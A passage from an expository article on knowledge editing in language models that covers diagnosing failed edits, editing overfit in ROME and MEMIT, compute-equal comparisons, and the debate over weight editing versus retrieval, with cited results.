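3. Ask the edited model who founded Microsoft and where Jobs studied. If it gets the first wrong, the edit itself didn't work. If it gets the second wrong, ask the unedited model too, to see whether the edit damaged that fact or the model never knew it.
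4. Put "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft" in the unedited model's prompt and ask about the college. If it fails here, the inference may be too hard for the model.
5. Ask the unedited model a similar question about facts it learned in training, such as which university the founder of Amazon attended. A model that passes step 4 but fails here can reason from a fact in its prompt but has trouble combining facts stored in its weights. Changing one stored fact is unlikely to fix that.
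6. If none of these checks explains the failure, the editing method is the most likely cause.

The fourth step matters because models often fail it. Thede and colleagues gave five models the stored facts needed for two-step questions from WikiBigEdit. Even when the search found both facts, the models did little better than with only the first. Blaming a weight edit for such a failure would be a mistake. A single question can fail by chance, so the procedure works best on a set of failures. An editor can then report how many failures each step explains.

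Sometimes the wrong answer suggests that the editing method caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues found that edited models often answered questions like the one about the college with "Steve Jobs". GPT-J gave such answers an average probability of 0.27 percent before editing, 41.0 percent after editing with ROME, and 25.8 percent after editing with MEMIT. An ambiguous target can't explain this mistake, because a person isn't a college under any interpretation of the edit, and neither can a general weakness at reasoning, because the unedited model hardly ever made it.

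Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit. The method strengthens the link between the words of the prompt and the new answer, so the model gives the new answer wherever similar words appear. Comparing the probabilities of the correct answer and the old one can hide this problem. After edits with ROME, the correct answer was more probable than the old one in 80.9 percent of cases, but more probable than the edit's target in only 34.9 percent.

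Their remedy trains the edited model to process the new fact as the unedited model would if the fact were in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the probability of the misplaced answer from 41.0 to 11.1 percent, but the probability of the correct answer fell slightly, from 18.0 to 17.2 percent.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method can also do better simply because it uses more computation. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had compared methods using the same amount of computation. They note that most methods need no more than 20 to 40 training steps, but that a future method could use many more, for example by searching through related facts and making them consistent. Unless computation is held equal, a reader can't tell whether such a method does better because of its design or because of the extra computation. The amount of computation also matters in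 practice to anyone with thousands of edits to make.

The budget has to cover both making the edits and answering questions afterwards. Changing the weights takes time for every edit but usually adds nothing to later answers. Retrieval makes adding a fact cheap but lengthens every answer. Suppose a weight edit takes $a$ seconds longer than storing a fact, and retrieval adds $b$ seconds to each answer. For $N$ edits and $Q$ questions, retrieval uses less time overall if

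$$Qb < Na.$$

If $a$ is 10 seconds, $b$ is half a second and there are 1,000 edits, retrieval takes less total time for up to 20,000 questions. A small firm's internal assistant might never receive that many, but a popular chatbot would soon reach that number.

In Thede and colleagues' tests, the best method depended on how much time was allowed for answering. Over about 500,000 updates, retrieval was far more accurate than any editing method they tested, but it took up to twice as long to answer. When they allowed no extra time, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning matched or beat the specialised editing methods. It did best when they blended each newly trained set of changes with the earlier ones, which reduced forgetting. This comparison equalises only answering time. A full comparison would also count training, since the fine-tuning went through each batch of updates ten times.

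### Whether to edit weights at all

Pinter and Elhadad think model editing is a mistake. They argue that a language model is a poor place to keep facts because its training rewards plausible text. If most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a well-trained model would write it too. Facts are also too numerous and change too fast for anyone to edit them one by one. Wikidata had more than 107 million entries in October 2023. Choosing which facts to update would bias the model towards popular subjects.

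They also doubt that the goal is achievable. Keeping a set of beliefs consistent after a change is computationally hard even for systems built on explicit logic, so they expect editing to do it only roughly. Some questions should also be challenged rather than given a new answer. If someone asks which government agency faked the moon landing, replacing one agency with another doesn't improve the answer.

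Pinter and Elhadad recommend retrieval and attribution instead of weight editing, because they consider the goals of these methods better defined. With retrieval, an edit is a change to a database, and the model can cite the document it used. Attribution aims to tie each generated statement to an identified source. A reader can then check whether the source supports the statement without working out what the model ought to believe. Pinter and Elhadad still accept weight editing as a tool for studying how models work.

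Hase and colleagues take the opposite position, that editing is necessary because models should be able to learn new facts over time and people should be able to control individual beliefs inside them. Their examples include removing sensitive information and adjusting beliefs that affect whether a model behaves safely. Retrieval is a weak substitute in such cases. Adding a document to a store doesn't remove a private address from the weights, and anyone who runs the model without the store is using the unchanged model. This is a good reason to want weight editing, but it doesn't show that current methods can do it.

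More recent evidence favours retrieval for keeping facts up to date. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested nine weight-changing methods and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge the models' freely generated answers. A simple retrieval method called SCR, which puts selected stored facts in the prompt, beat all nine. The table shows some of their zsRE results, in percent, after successive edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model.

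| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Consequence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

Edits could make the reasoning model produce the right next token, but its written reasoning then often went back to the outdated fact or invented an explanation for the new one. Scoring a short answer with teacher forcing would not detect either problem.

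To explain the damage, Ren and colleagues point out that a model's internal states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k$ measures the variation along direction $k$ over $n$ samples, and an edit shifts a state by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Where $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small shift is large compared with normal variation. Ren and colleagues suggest that such distortions spread through later layers and build up over many edits. The arithmetic is correct, but the output may not depend much on a direction in which the states hardly vary. For ROME, larger distortions were associated with lower efficacy (a rank correlation of −0.86), but for AlphaEdit there was no clear relationship. Distortion and damage both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they could rise together without one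 causing the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

Their broader conclusion, that weight edits consistently damage a model's core abilities, is also a little too strong. After 100 edits, the reasoning model's math accuracy was close to zero with ROME but almost unchanged with AlphaEdit. They say their findings don't rule out weight editing under careful constraints.

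### When retrieved and stored facts conflict

SCR scored 45.3 percent on consequence tests, six times AlphaEdit's score, so even the best method failed more than half of them. Retrieval doesn't remove the old facts from the weights, so the model has to combine two sources that may conflict. Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge this problem. They cite tests in which GPT-3 often gave outdated answers even after receiving current documents, and they note that a reader may not be able to tell whether a sentence came from the document or the weights.

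A developer could train the model to trust the document whenever it conflicts with the weights. This works for a direct contradiction. If a stored report places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should answer "Rome". But the report may not cover whether the tower is visible from the Trocadéro, and the weights contain an answer. To detect the conflict, the model has to infer that a tower in Rome can't be seen from Paris. To answer questions about 1900, it also has to determine whether the report describes a move or corrects an old mistake. A weight edit leaves the same choices open.

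Retrieval makes some of them easier, because a store can hold a whole dated article instead of a triple. But an editor could use the same article to specify a weight edit.

Attribution also helps by showing the reader which facts the model held fixed. For example, to support the statement that the tower is now in Italy, the model would need to cite both the report and a source for the fact it held fixed, that Rome is in Italy. But accurate sources on someone's architecture degree and on graduates' careers would not establish how likely that person is to be an architect.
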